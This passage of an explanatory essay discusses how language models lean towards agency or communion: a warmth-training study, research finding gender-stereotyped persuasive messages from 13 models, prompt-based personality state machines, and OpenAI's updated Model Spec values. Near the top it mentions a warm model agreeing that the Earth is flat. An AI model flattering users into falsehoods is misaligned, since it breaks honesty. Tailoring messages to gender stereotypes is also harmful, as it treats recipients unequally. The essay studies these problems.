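None of these experiments measured whether a model values communion. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether a reply leads users to infer good intentions, and their automatic measure is how much more likely the text is after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". A model could write like a friend and still recommend career over family every time. Agreeing that the Earth is flat is also a poor example of communion, because communion includes honesty. We can't infer from the warmth study that Gemma-based assistants make more mistakes than Llama-based ones. Ranking the agency and communion nouns before and after warmth training would show whether a warm style is connected to a leaning towards communion.

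### When the balance depends on the recipient

A single score for a model's leaning can also hide differences in how it treats people. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for persuasive messages, such as one inviting a sibling to learn a language together. Each request had two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender. Llama 3.3 wrote to the brother that a new language could be a "game-changer" for their careers, and to the sister that learning one was a chance to spend "quality time together".

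GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, including agentic and communal language. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. Across the models, messages to women were more communal, affectionate and polite, while messages to men were more agentic and direct. The pattern also appeared in political arguments aimed at male or female audiences, though the researchers excluded three models that refused too many of those requests.

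GPT-4o's judgments may reflect the same stereotype, and the text often revealed the recipient's gender ("Hey bro"). Pauli and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, but an ideal test would remove such cues before judging. The sibling example is still clear enough without a judge.

Choosing a different base model may not solve this problem. The 13 models included versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, though not Gemma. A developer could also make a model more communal overall and leave the gap between men and women unchanged. Suppose messages to women score 6 for communion and messages to men score 4. Raising both by one point changes the average from 5 to 6, but the model still writes to a sister about closeness and to a brother about his career. Developers would have to test the same request with different recipients and decide which differences are useful personalisation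 and which are stereotypes.

### What developers can adjust

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, and they can set agency and communion separately. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026), a model has a set of levels for each dimension and a system prompt for each level. A second model scores the user's messages. The system then chooses the next level at random, with probabilities that depend on the current level (weighted 0.5 in the researchers' preferred settings), the record of earlier probabilities (0.3), the default level (0.1) and the user's behaviour (0.1).

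Suppose there are three levels of communion, the current and default levels are both medium, and the earlier probabilities were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for low, medium and high. If the user is hostile and this favours the low level, the probability of turning cold is

$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.16$$

and the probability of staying at medium is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. The character therefore doesn't turn cold after every rude remark, but continued hostility makes it more likely to. Pielage and colleagues built this for medical education, where students can practise calming someone down. Agency here means dominance, on a scale from submissive to dominant, so turning it up produces a bossier character and not necessarily one that values independence. Prompts also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so any underlying leaning remains when the prompt is gone.

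Developers can change a model's parameters by training it on preference data. Large amounts of ordinary preference data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but a more direct approach would be to have judges choose between equally good replies that differ mainly in agency or communion. The developer would also have to decide who the judges should be. Changing the pretraining data would affect the model most deeply but would be the most expensive option, and Christian and colleagues leave filtering, reweighting and adding text to future work.

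Whichever method developers use, standard benchmarks may miss the side effects, as they mostly did for the warm models. Tests should include users who are upset, users who are wrong and users who are both.

### "Human agency" in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also publish the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The description now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two differ in meaning from agency and communion, although they look similar.

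According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, so the agency in question is the user's. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ailing parent, a model that leans towards agency in the psychological sense might recommend the job, while one that leans towards communion might recommend staying. Either model could respect the user's agency by explaining the consequences and leaving the decision to them, or undermine it by pushing its own answer.

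OpenAI does not want its models to act on their own view of what is good for society. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier in 2026, the company explains that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

"Care" is closer to communion, since it includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. But Newsroom America reports that it also covers following professional norms and doing work people can rely on. Psychologists would partly class these as competence, a facet of agency. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully reflect the new version. It is exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.
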